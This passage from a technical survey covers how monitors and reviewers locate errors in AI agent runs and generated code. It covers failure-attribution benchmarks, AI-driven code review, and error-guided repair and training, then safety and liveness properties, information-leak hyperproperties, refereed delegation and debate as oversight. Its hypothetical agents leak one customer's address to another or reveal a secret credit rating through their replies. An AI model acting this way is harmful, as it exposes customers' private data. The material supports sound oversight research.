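Scores on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, are far higher. DeFA reached 80.3 percent on a sample of the collection's text runs, and *ReCast* reached 91.4 percent after training on other runs from it. But the runs contain planted errors, and even the whole-log strategy scored 69.7 percent with GLM-5.2, compared with 17.9 percent on Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

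### Judging every step

*AgentProcessBench* labels every step an agent takes instead of looking for a single cause. It covers 1,000 runs, some successful and some failed, by five models on 200 tasks, with 8,509 labelled steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. The 0 label is for exploration, such as trying a valid web address and finding the page missing.

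Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps. They could consult labels from three language models, but each model's labels matched the final ones on only 67 to 72 percent of the steps. The 20 models tested as judges leaned towards approving steps and had trouble telling harmless exploration from error.

The benchmark also measures how often a judge finds the first error, which is harder than judging a typical step because the judge must also approve every earlier step. If a judge has an independent 90 percent chance of being right about each step, it will correctly locate a first error at step 5 in 59 percent of such runs (0.9⁵), and one at step 15 in 21 percent (0.9¹⁵).

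The share of correct steps alone can be misleading for another reason. The smallest of the five models that generated the runs completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

Some of these runs are conversations with a customer, whose message may introduce the error. In one, the agent accepted a claim that it should have checked with a tool. Accepting the claim was the faulty step, but a monitor could also look for that step by ranking the customer's statements from most to least likely to be invalid.

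Suppose that a traveller asks to change a booking and, over a long exchange, makes four statements that affect what the agent should do:

| Statement | Probability that it is invalid |
|---|---|
| "The airline cancelled my original flight" | 0.50 |
| "I have gold status" | 0.20 |
| "I need to leave on 12 May, not 10 May" | 0.05 |
| "I would like an aisle seat" | 0.01 |

If the probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one statement is invalid is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.99), about 62 percent. Checking the top two against the airline's records would find an invalid statement 60 percent of the time, so checking the other two would add little. The ranking does not show which statement made the run fail, so the monitor would still have to apply the counterfactual test. For example, if gold status had no bearing on the change, a false claim about it would not have affected the outcome.

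### Is there always one decisive step?

Nearly every accuracy figure for Who&When depends on the assumption that each failed run has one right answer. Yeh and colleagues reject this assumption for their own labels. They count a step as contributing to the failure if it is wrong given what came before, isn't corrected later and affects the result, whether or not fixing it alone would have made the run succeed. They do this because agents often fail through several errors that add up, and because annotators have to apply the counterfactual test by judgement, without rerunning the agents.

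The three experts who annotated Who&When each marked between 15 and 30 percent of their initial labels as uncertain, and they settled these by discussion. When a run contained several mistakes, they had to pick the most serious one. The formal definition requires the earliest mistake that passes the test, which can be a different step. DeFA departs from the definition in a similar way. When several corrections seem sufficient, its judge compares how directly each step explains the failure.

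*AgentProcessBench* also argues that runs fail through an accumulation of mistakes, because 32 to 65 percent of the steps in failed runs are wrong, depending on the source of the tasks. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the benchmark also marks every step that depends on an uncorrected error as wrong. If an agent misreads a table at step 3 and builds on the misreading until step 10, all eight steps are marked wrong, so a high percentage can come from one mistake or from many.

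As a compromise, Rafi and colleagues define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction together would make the run succeed. This may be a single step, but if the agent edited the wrong row and also entered the wrong price, the set contains both steps. The definition handles joint causes, but FALAT's experiments still use the benchmark's single labels. Who&When Pro allows for some of the ambiguity by accepting more than one answer for certain runs.

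The single label is still useful. In the film-ranking run, one omission explains the wrong count, and it would be odd to blame anything else. The label is least reliable in long runs with several uncorrected mistakes, where the methods also score worst. Some of their apparent errors may be defensible answers that the annotators didn't choose. Rerunning the agents with each candidate step corrected would settle many of these cases, but as Yeh and colleagues point out, this requires an environment that can be restored to its state at any step, and most deployed agents don't work in one.

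## What an error's location is worth in review and repair

Locating an error helps only if a person or a model then acts on the location. In software, this is often a reviewer who has more code than they have time to read, but it can also be a model that has to correct its own answer.

### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposed edit that a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90 percent of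 its pull requests to AI.

The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
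|---|---|---|
| a review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a person's review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure doesn't count unnoticed faults. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may not see such rapid growth.

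The change is less advanced in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the study. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without these traces, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

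### A budget of 100 lines

Suppose that a change contains 1,000 lines, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to read 100. A monitor ranks the lines and the reviewer reads the top 100. If h is the share of the wrong lines that are in the top 100, and d is the chance that the reviewer recognises a wrong line on reading it, the reviewer finds

50 × h × d

wrong lines on average. The table shows how many remain uncaught.

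| Wrong lines in the top 100 | Uncaught if d = 1 | Uncaught if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random order) | 45 | 47 |
| 20% | 40 | 44 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 80% | 10 | 26 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Existing methods can be near the top of this table. CoHalLo had to cover 15.5 percent of the code to reach a fifth of the wrong lines, so at that rate fewer than 10 of the 50 wrong lines would be in the top 100. Results may be somewhat better in practice, because one fault often affects several neighbouring lines, and a reviewer who notices one of them may find the others.

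A good ranking can also do harm. A reviewer with d = 0.6 who reads all 1,000 lines finds 30 of the wrong ones. If the same reviewer trusts a monitor with h = 0.5 and reads only the top 100, they find 15. The ranking saves 90 percent of the reading time, but it improves the result only if the reviewer could not have read everything or if it also makes wrong lines easier to recognise.

### Highlights that programmers can use

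In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting parts of a program helps people correct it. For each of three short Python tasks, they obtained a faulty solution from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and prepared two sets of highlights. One set marked the tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. The other marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit, which the researchers identified by having six other programmers correct each solution and selecting the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both sets covered about the same amount of text.

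Thirty programmers at a large technology company then corrected all three solutions, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlight. They had ten minutes for each task and could run a set of tests at any time.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | **8.61** |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | **44%** |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | **50%** |
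| Characters added | 149 | 122 | **92** |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | **3.92** |

The programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones. The speed advantage over having no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), though the programmers did add significantly fewer characters. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, since it cut off fewer people in the likely-edit condition.

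The low-probability highlights brought no measurable benefit. Many of them marked places where the model had a free choice, such as the start of a class, a condition or a new name.

Highlighting a plausible place did make people more likely to edit it. They edited 64.7 percent of the tokens marked as likely edits, compared with 46.5 percent of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. For low-probability tokens, highlighting raised the share edited from 23.2 to 26.1 percent. In the budget example, good highlights could therefore raise d as well as h.

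These conditions were nearly ideal, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same solutions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general tool could learn from the edits that users of coding assistants make. Such a tool would not learn to highlight mistakes that those users routinely leave in place.

Participants gave even the better highlights only a neutral rating for usefulness. One did not know whether to delete a highlighted token or add something to it. A highlight shows which part of the output may be wrong but not which clause of the specification it breaks. Several participants asked for that kind of explanation but had little interest in exact probabilities.

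### Lines that nobody highlighted

Several participants assumed that unhighlighted code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

One task, which asked for a function that writes a number in base 7, shows how this could go wrong. Codex's solution added a stray 0 to every result, and the likely-edit highlights marked exactly that 0. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still mishandled one edge case because it had no code for that case. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights submitted this version, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the oversight. But the three with likely-edit highlights submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for the two with no highlights,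 which is consistent with trusting the highlights too much.

A team can estimate what its monitor misses by having reviewers also read some randomly chosen unhighlighted lines. In the 1,000-line example with h = 0.5, the 900 lines outside the top 100 contain 25 wrong ones. Twenty random lines from these would contain about 0.6 wrong lines on average, too few to judge a single review. Over 50 similar reviews, they would contain about 28, enough for a rough estimate. The random lines would take up a fifth of the reading time.

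### Correcting an answer from a known location

Models face a similar problem when they revise their own answers. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. Models of the time generally struggled to find mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers gave them the true location of the mistake and had them go back and continue from there, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

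Samanta and colleagues, who built the Thought-ICS system, find this unsurprising, because continuing from a correct beginning requires only the ability to solve the problem. A model given the error's true location also learns that its solution is wrong. Without that information, it may change an answer that was already right.

Thought-ICS has the model locate its own errors. When the model was told which final answers were wrong, its new attempts succeeded two to four times as often if the text it kept contained no error. Easier problems may explain some of this difference, since a model is probably better at both finding and correcting mistakes on them.

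When the model also had to judge its own final answers, it did more harm than good. With one self-check per round, it spoiled 10.9 percent of the right answers and corrected 6.2 percent of the wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers were right at the start, it would spoil six or seven and correct two or three.

Searching for the wrong step also helped the system decide when to discard its revisions. Sometimes the self-check rejected an answer but the model then found no wrong step, which may mean there wasn't one. Among initially right answers, the system had already made 51 percent wrong by the time revision ended this way, and 77 percent when it used up all the permitted rounds. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return the original answer in both situations, and it then fixed more answers than it spoiled.

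### A suspicious line and a failed test

When a program fails a test, a model revising the code can receive evidence of the failure as well as a suspected location for the error. In *FLARE*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured what each contributes.

FLARE takes the probability of each token in a generated program and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up each name or symbol. If the model wrote `max_retries` as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the whole name gets 0.68. A small neural network then takes the program as a sequence of these units, each with its text, grammatical type and probability, and gives each unit a suspicion score. A line's score is the highest score of any unit in it. Yao and colleagues trained the network on 10,504 faulty programs written by 11 models, with the first wrong token labelled in each.

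If the program fails the tests supplied with the task, FLARE writes a separate prompt for each of the k most suspicious lines. The prompt contains the task, the program, the test results and that one line. The language model replies with a complete new program, so it can change other lines or insert missing code. FLARE keeps the version that passes the most tests and repeats the process up to five times. Hidden tests determine the final score.

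The researchers labelled 100 failed programs by hand. The top-ranked line was the right one in 67 of them, compared with 51 when they just asked a language model. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o mini solved with different information in the prompt. Without any revision, the model solved 44.0 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks and 36.2 percent of BigCodeBench tasks.

| Information in the prompt | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 | LiveCodeBench, k = 10 | BigCodeBench, k = 1 | BigCodeBench, k = 10 |
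|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.3 | 58.3 | 53.8 | 59.5 |
| Suspicious line only | 50.9 | 55.4 | 50.4 | 58.4 |
| Both | **54.9** | **65.1** | **58.5** | **69.6** |

Combining the test results with the suspicious line was best throughout. With k = 1, its lead on LiveCodeBench was only seven or eight tasks out of 175, which could easily be chance. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks, the combination solved 54 more tasks than the test results alone. The "suspicious line only" version still depends on tests, because FLARE uses them to decide when to stop and which revision to keep.

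With k = 10, the suspicious lines may help by varying the prompts, whether or not they locate the error. Ten prompts about ten different lines probably lead to more varied revisions than ten copies of the same prompt, which makes it more likely that at least one revision works. A comparison with randomly chosen lines would show how much of the gain depends on locating the error.

Starting again can also work nearly as well as repairing a faulty solution. When GPT-4o mini wrote ten new solutions and kept the one that passed the most supplied tests, it solved 63.4 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks, three fewer tasks than FLARE, with a similar amount of computation. On BigCodeBench, it solved 62.0 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for FLARE.

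Yao and colleagues also inspected 418 programs that remained wrong after all revisions. In 253 of them, the suspicious lines were useful, but the model could not work out the reasoning or algorithm it needed. In another 88, it had misunderstood the task. Better localisation alone would probably not have fixed most of these.

### Restarting from the error during training

Locations can also help a model learn to make fewer errors. A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, has a model write several solutions to a problem and rewards each according to its final answer. If solution i receives reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, training encourages or discourages the solution according to its *advantage*:

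Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Every token in the solution has the same advantage. If nine steps are sound and the tenth is wrong, training discourages all ten.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes SRPO, a training method that concentrates on what follows the error. The model reads one of its failed solutions and identifies the first wrong step. It then writes four new continuations from just before that step. If one succeeds and three fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. SRPO applies these advantages only to the continuations, so the shared beginning is neither encouraged nor discouraged. The model also writes four complete solutions, which SRPO treats in the usual way.

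In theory, choosing the right place to restart can save a lot of computation. Let p be the share of points in the model's solutions where a clearly better next step exists. With random restarts, the number of samples needed for a reliable update is proportional to 1/p². Locating those points perfectly would remove this factor, which is 100 when p = 0.1.

The researchers compared SRPO with GRPO and with restarts from random steps, each using eight solutions or continuations per problem. They trained two models on 400 Olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten collections. SRPO had the best result on seven collections with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table gives selected percentage scores, averaged over three training runs.

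| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Random restarts | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Olympiad mathematics | **26.0** | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | **80.6** |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | **45.5** |
| OLMo, common sense | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | **74.8** |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | **54.5** |

For Qwen, random restarts achieved most of the gain in common sense and physics, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from restarting at all. For OLMo, random restarts lowered the scores and the results varied widely from run to run, while SRPO was much more stable. Neither kind of restart improved Qwen on the type of problem used in training, which makes it harder to tell what the model had learned.

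In a separate experiment on programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as the other two methods two to three times faster. Training and evaluation used different tests but the same 383 problems, so the speedup may not carry over to new problems.

In the programming experiment, about half of the restart points the model chose came too late to remove its own error, according to Claude Opus 4.5, which Samanta and colleagues used as a reference. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases when the kept text was free of errors, and in 16.3 percent when it wasn't. A more accurate localiser would probably make training more efficient.

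### When an automated reviewer should comment

At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. A team that sets up such a bot has to choose a confidence threshold for posting comments. Suppose a series of changes contains 100 faults, and developers need three minutes to check each comment. One bot comments on anything doubtful, while another comments only when its confidence is fairly high.

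| | Broad bot | Selective bot |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 320 | 10 |
| Time to check every comment | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Faults found per hour | 4 | 16 |

If developers check every comment, the broad bot finds twice as many faults as the selective bot. But four out of five of its comments are wrong, and people soon stop reading comments like that. One participant in the highlighting study called the low-probability highlights "noise" and ignored them. If developers check only a third of the broad bot's comments but 90 percent of the selective bot's, they find about 27 faults with the broad bot and 36 with the selective one. The broad bot is better only if developers check its comments more than half as often as the selective bot's.

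False alarms do even more harm if a model acts on them without asking anyone, as with the spoiled answers in Thought-ICS. These are good reasons to prefer a reviewer that raises few false alarms, even if it misses many faults.

This preference makes sense as long as a person also reads the code and may notice some of the 60 faults the selective bot misses. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Any fault the bot misses there goes straight into the shared code, so a bot that replaces human review needs to catch far more faults than one that supplements it, even if it also raises more false alarms.

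## Violations with no single place in the output

Some departures can't be attached to a line, the way a review bot attaches its comments, because no single line, sentence or step is wrong. A monitor can still report something useful about these departures, but it often can't give a location.

### Missing code

Suppose a model forgets the exception in the circular shift altogether:

```
1  def circular_shift(x, shift):
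2      s = str(x)
3      return s[-shift:] + s[:-shift]
```

For x = 97 and shift = 8, this function returns "97" instead of "79". A correct version could keep all three of its lines unchanged. The departure is an omission, since no code reverses the digits when the shift exceeds the number of digits. Test coverage can't help locate it because the function has no branches, so every test runs every line and Ochiai gives every line the same score.

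A dataset of labelled tokens has to assign the omission to some token. The smallest patch inserts the missing check before line 3, so the labelling rule of Gros and Devanbu marks the next token, probably `return`, as wrong, and line 3 counts as wrong. This choice of line is a convention, because a rule that labelled the token before the gap would mark line 2. The original rule would also mark line 2 if the patch inserted the same check one line earlier, where it would work equally well.

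Code missing from the end is even harder to label. If a function builds the right list but never returns it, the patch adds a line after the last token. The rule, read literally, would then label every token correct even though the program failed its tests.

A monitor can find omissions by looking for the part of the output that implements each clause of the specification. It can then report any clause that nothing implements, along with an input that shows the gap and where the missing code could go. In the function above, the code could go anywhere before line 3.

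### A method that cannot work

Suppose a task asks for the fewest coins that make up a given amount, and a program repeatedly takes the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 from 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 needs only two coins. Every line correctly carries out the method, but the method doesn't always find the fewest coins. A repair would replace most of the program, so the violation's location would be most of the program too.

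Patch sizes give a rough idea of how often this happens. The table shows what happened to GPT-4o's failed programs in Gros and Devanbu's data. The percentages are the average share of a program's tokens that the patch did not keep.

| Problems | Failed | Patched by a model | Tokens changed | Patched from the reference | Tokens changed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25 | 22 | 16% | 2 | 47% | 1 |
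| MBPP+ | 83 | 54 | 18% | 26 | 71% | 3 |
| RepoCod | 151 | 65 | 28% | 84 | 64% | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 694 | 293 | **46%** | 0 | – | **401** |

A typical patch changes a small part of the program on the short exercises, but nearly half of it on LiveCodeBench's competition problems. Bergstra limits a single fault to 5 percent of a program and suggests that all of a program's faults together should not exceed about 25 percent. By that standard, the average LiveCodeBench patch is too large to count as a list of faults.

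However, a large patch doesn't prove that the method was wrong. It may combine several small, separate corrections, or the repairing model may have rewritten more than it needed to. Patches taken from a reference solution are even weaker evidence. Gros and Devanbu note that a failed program often looks quite different from the reference even though a small change would fix it.

The 401 dropped programs are a bigger problem for the dataset's users. LiveCodeBench provides no reference solutions, so these are the programs that neither repairing model could patch. Dropping them probably biases the dataset towards local errors, since a model can correct a wrong comparison more easily than it can invent a new algorithm.

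The effect could be large. The real success rates are unknown, but suppose the repairing models fix 80 percent of the programs with a local error and 20 percent of the others. They would then patch 293 of the 694 failures if about 257 (37 percent) had local errors. About 206 of the 293 patched programs (70 percent) would have local errors. Dropping the unpatched failures also made GPT-4o's code look better than it was. GPT-4o solved 34 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems, but 55 percent of its programs that remain in the dataset are correct.

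Some of the 401 programs for which the two models found no patch may still have had local errors. The models may have misunderstood a hard problem, or missed a one-symbol correction that a person would have seen.

Where the method is wrong, a monitor can name the method and give a counterexample, such as the coins above. It can also look for the fault outside the code. Bergstra quotes other researchers' observation that most faults recorded as code faults are really design faults, and he holds that a program that meets its design objectives contains no program fault. If the model wrote a plan before the program, the plan's sentence "take the largest coin first" may be a good location for the fault, even though no line of the code is.

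### Two parts that disagree

One function in a program records temperatures in Celsius, and another reads them as Fahrenheit to decide when to sound a frost alarm. Each function would work if the other used the same unit. A developer can fix the program by changing the first to Fahrenheit or the second to Celsius, but making both changes leaves the functions mismatched again. The same was true of the loop in Diallo and colleagues that summed the wrong elements of an array.

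Separate probabilities for each line can't express that exactly one of two lines needs to change. Suppose the dataset's patch changes one of the two conflicting functions, and nothing in the program indicates which. Even a monitor that understands the conflict perfectly can do no better than give each of the two relevant lines a probability of 50 percent. It would give the same probabilities if each line had an even chance of needing a change independently of the other, in which case both would need one a quarter of the time.

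A contradiction in prose also has no single location. If a report gives 120 participants in its summary and 140 in its results, a monitor that checks it from top to bottom will reject the second figure only because it comes second. The original records might show that the first was wrong. Without those records, the monitor should report both passages as contradictory.

### Runs with no point of no return

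An agent that answers customers' messages for weeks has to meet requirements that apply to its whole run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such runs, and a run satisfies the property if it belongs to the set.

A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. For example, the agent must never send one customer's address to another. Let σᵢ be the first i states of a run σ, and let β be any continuation. P is a safety property if every run σ that violates it has a point beyond rescue:

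σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

The opening stretch σᵢ is called a *bad prefix*. The violation has a definite location, at the end of the shortest bad prefix. For the leaked address, this is the moment the agent sends it.

The mistake may have begun before that moment. For example, the agent may have opened the wrong customer's file ten steps earlier. Returning a wrong result is also a safety violation, and the bad prefix ends when the program returns. This matches the verifier's report on the faulty circular shift, which marked the return on line 4 although the wrong symbol was on line 3.

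A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every message. However long the run has lasted, it could still satisfy the property. For every finite opening stretch α,

there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

If the agent never replies to a message, the run violates the property. But the agent could have replied at any time, so there was no moment when it became too late.

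Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the program returns the right result" combines "it never returns a wrong result" with "it eventually stops". A run that violates a requirement therefore either has a bad prefix, which ends at a definite point, or violates only the liveness part and has no bad prefix.

The definition of liveness allows any continuation, including ones that this agent could never produce. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's contact details at step 7. A reply is still possible in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but not in practice. A monitor with enough information about the agent and its environment could reasonably locate the violation at step 7. If the agent could have replied but never did, the monitor would find no such step, just as a solution whose chance of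 success declines gradually has no step where that chance drops sharply.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the agent must reply within 24 hours, the violation occurs when the deadline passes without a reply. The agent may be correctly doing something else at that moment, so a reviewer learns little from the step in progress. A more helpful report would identify the message and how long it has gone unanswered.

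### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose that the same agent can see each customer's credit rating but must not reveal it. Two customers ask the same question:

| | Question | Credit rating (secret) | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | "Can I pay in instalments?" | good | "Yes, over 12 months." |
| Run B | "Can I pay in instalments?" | poor | "Please pay in full." |

Neither reply mentions a rating, and either would be acceptable if every customer received it. A reader has to compare the two logs to see that the reply depends on the secret rating, which means a customer could work out their rating from the answer.

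A requirement on a whole set of runs is a *hyperproperty*. A limit on average response time is one example, since one slow reply does not necessarily violate it. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) credits Clarkson and Schneider with extending safety to such requirements. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if a finite set of unfinished runs is enough to show a violation. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) calls it *k-safety* if showing a violation never takes more than k runs.

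The credit agent breaks the rule of *non-interference*. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives this rule in a simple form, which requires any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same observable output. This is a 2-safety property but not a 1-safety property, so it takes two runs to show a violation.

A violation that involves a pair of runs can still have a location, in a sense. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes *self-composition*, a standard technique that runs two copies of a system side by side and treats them as one larger system. In the combined run, the violation begins where the two outputs first differ. For the credit agent, this is the first word of the reply. A monitor can look for such pairs by repeating a run with only the secret changed.

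Language models complicate the test because they often sample their answers. The same question with the same rating might get "yes" one time and "no" the next, which would violate simple non-interference without revealing anything. A weaker rule, *generalised non-interference*, allows for this. For any two runs, a third run must be possible with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. If a customer with a good rating can get "yes", a customer with a poor rating who asks the same question must also be able to get "yes".

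No number of observed runs can show that the agent violates this rule. *Verifying Hyperliveness* explains that adding the missing third runs makes any violating set satisfy the rule. Even if a monitor has recorded a thousand customers with poor ratings and none got "yes", the next one still might. Establishing a violation would require knowing everything the agent could do.

The rule can also be too lenient. If good ratings lead to "yes" 90 percent of the time and poor ratings 10 percent of the time, both answers are possible with either rating, so the agent satisfies the rule even though its reply reveals a lot about the rating. For a sampled model, the most useful report is probably a comparison of how often each answer occurs under each secret, along with the number of runs.

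### Steps that fail only together

An agent has $1,000 to arrange a trip. At step 3 it books a hotel for $600, and at step 7 it books a flight for $600. Either booking would be affordable if the other were cheaper, but together they exceed the budget.

The table shows what happens if someone replaces one or both bookings with a $300 alternative. For comparison, the last column shows the earlier case of an agent that edited the wrong spreadsheet row and entered the wrong price.

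| Steps corrected | Trip | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | fails | fails |
| First only | succeeds | fails |
| Second only | succeeds | fails |
| Both | succeeds | succeeds |

The usual test for a decisive step replaces one step at a time. For the trip, K(τ) contains both steps, so the decisive step is the earlier one, the hotel. If the agent had booked the flight first, the decisive step would have been the flight. For the spreadsheet, K(τ) is empty, so the test identifies no decisive step, although both steps are wrong.

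The budget is also a safety property, and the shortest bad prefix ends at step 7, when spending passes $1,000. Two reasonable definitions therefore give different locations for the same overspend. A method that always returns one agent and one step, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* does, must omit half of the explanation.

Yeh and colleagues instead label every step that contributed to a failure. In their 88 failed runs, they marked an average of 1.56 steps per run, and as many as 12 in one run. This method works well for the spreadsheet because both mistakes count. It works less well for the trip because a step counts only if it was wrong given what came before it. The hotel booking wasn't wrong when it was made, so only the flight booking would count. If two agents had made the bookings without being able to see each other's spending,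 arguably neither booking would count.

When several steps jointly cause a violation, a monitor should report how they combine as well as which ones they are. Changing either booking is enough to fix the trip, whereas the spreadsheet needs both corrections. Finding joint causes can take many tests, since a run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. In practice, the monitor would have to start from a short list of likely steps.

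### Readers who disagree about the requirement

A model is asked to sort composers by surname and returns "Bach, van Beethoven, Chopin". A reader who files van Beethoven under B accepts the list, while one who files him under V considers the order wrong. They disagree about whether the output departs from the specification, even though they agree on what the output says.

Even when everyone knows that an output failed, people can disagree about what the model should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently examined 289 failed agent runs. They marked each step that they thought had contributed to the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and a single expert marked 56.1 percent.

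According to In and colleagues, the experts disagree because they have different ideas of a correct strategy. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats an early attempt to write code as the mistake. Another considers starting with code acceptable and blames a different step. Some of the disagreement may have a simpler cause, such as an expert overlooking a step in a long log. The experts didn't discuss their answers, so the percentages don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

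In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them, rather than choosing one location. They asked language models to mark steps in the same runs, ranked those steps by how often the models agreed, and compared the two rankings. On their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, a ranking based on three answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by a hand-built team of agents, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Taking one answer from each of three models worked slightly better than taking three from the same model, with a best score of 0.50 on the hand-built runs.

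Models in earlier tests found the faulty step about as often as chance, which In and colleagues attribute to the single-answer benchmark and not to a lack of ability. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it used newer models as well as new labels and a more forgiving score, and any of these could have raised the results. Scoring the same answers by both methods would show how much of the improvement came from changing the benchmark.

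Ranking steps by expert consensus gives a developer a sensible reading order, but it doesn't rank them as causes. Several experts will probably notice an obvious error message, while only one may spot the odd decision that led to it. The experts' reasons are therefore worth keeping with the ranking, especially for steps that only one expert marked.

Repeated samples can reveal an ambiguity, because some answers will follow one reading and some the other. But Gros and Devanbu point out that samples may vary because the prompt is vague or because the training data is noisy, and a monitor can't tell which from the variation alone. It can check for ambiguity by writing out the competing readings and looking for an input on which they require different results, such as "van Beethoven" in the list of composers. The monitor can then report that the list is correct under one reading and wrong under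 the other, and ask the user which they meant.

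## Arguments known to be flawed whose flaw cannot be found

Sometimes, mostly in long arguments, everyone involved knows there is an error but nobody can find it, even though it has an exact location. This is easiest to understand by first looking at a kind of dispute in which the search always succeeds.

### Halving a disputed computation

Suppose two companies add up the same list of a million numbers and report different totals. A referee asks both for their running total after 500,000 numbers. If the two figures match, the companies diverged in the second half of the list, and otherwise in the first. The referee then does the same at the middle of that half, and so on. A dispute over n steps takes about log₂(n) rounds, or 20 for a million steps. At the end, the companies agree on the total before a certain number and disagree on the total after it, so the referee does that one addition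 and learns who got it wrong.

A single judge doing a binary search over an agent's log has to guess which half contains the mistake, but this referee determines it from the companies' own answers.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) credits this method, refereed delegation, to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and adapts it to machine learning. A customer pays several companies to train the same model. If the results differ, each company sends hashes (short fingerprints) of the model at intervals during training to the referee. The companies rerun the first interval that ends in different hashes, recording hashes more often, and repeat this until the dispute is down to one training step. A second phase narrows it to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee carries out with about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

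The referee accepts an honest company's result if at least one company is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that company's wrong result. The method also requires honest companies to get exactly the same numbers. Ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee this, because computers round after each addition and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes different chips add in the same order, but it increased the training time of a billion-parameter model by 67 percent on one processor and 374 percent on another.

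### From computations to arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to judge directly. One system defends an answer by splitting it into sub-claims. The other disputes one of them, and the first splits that sub-claim further. This repeats until a person can judge the disputed sub-claim.

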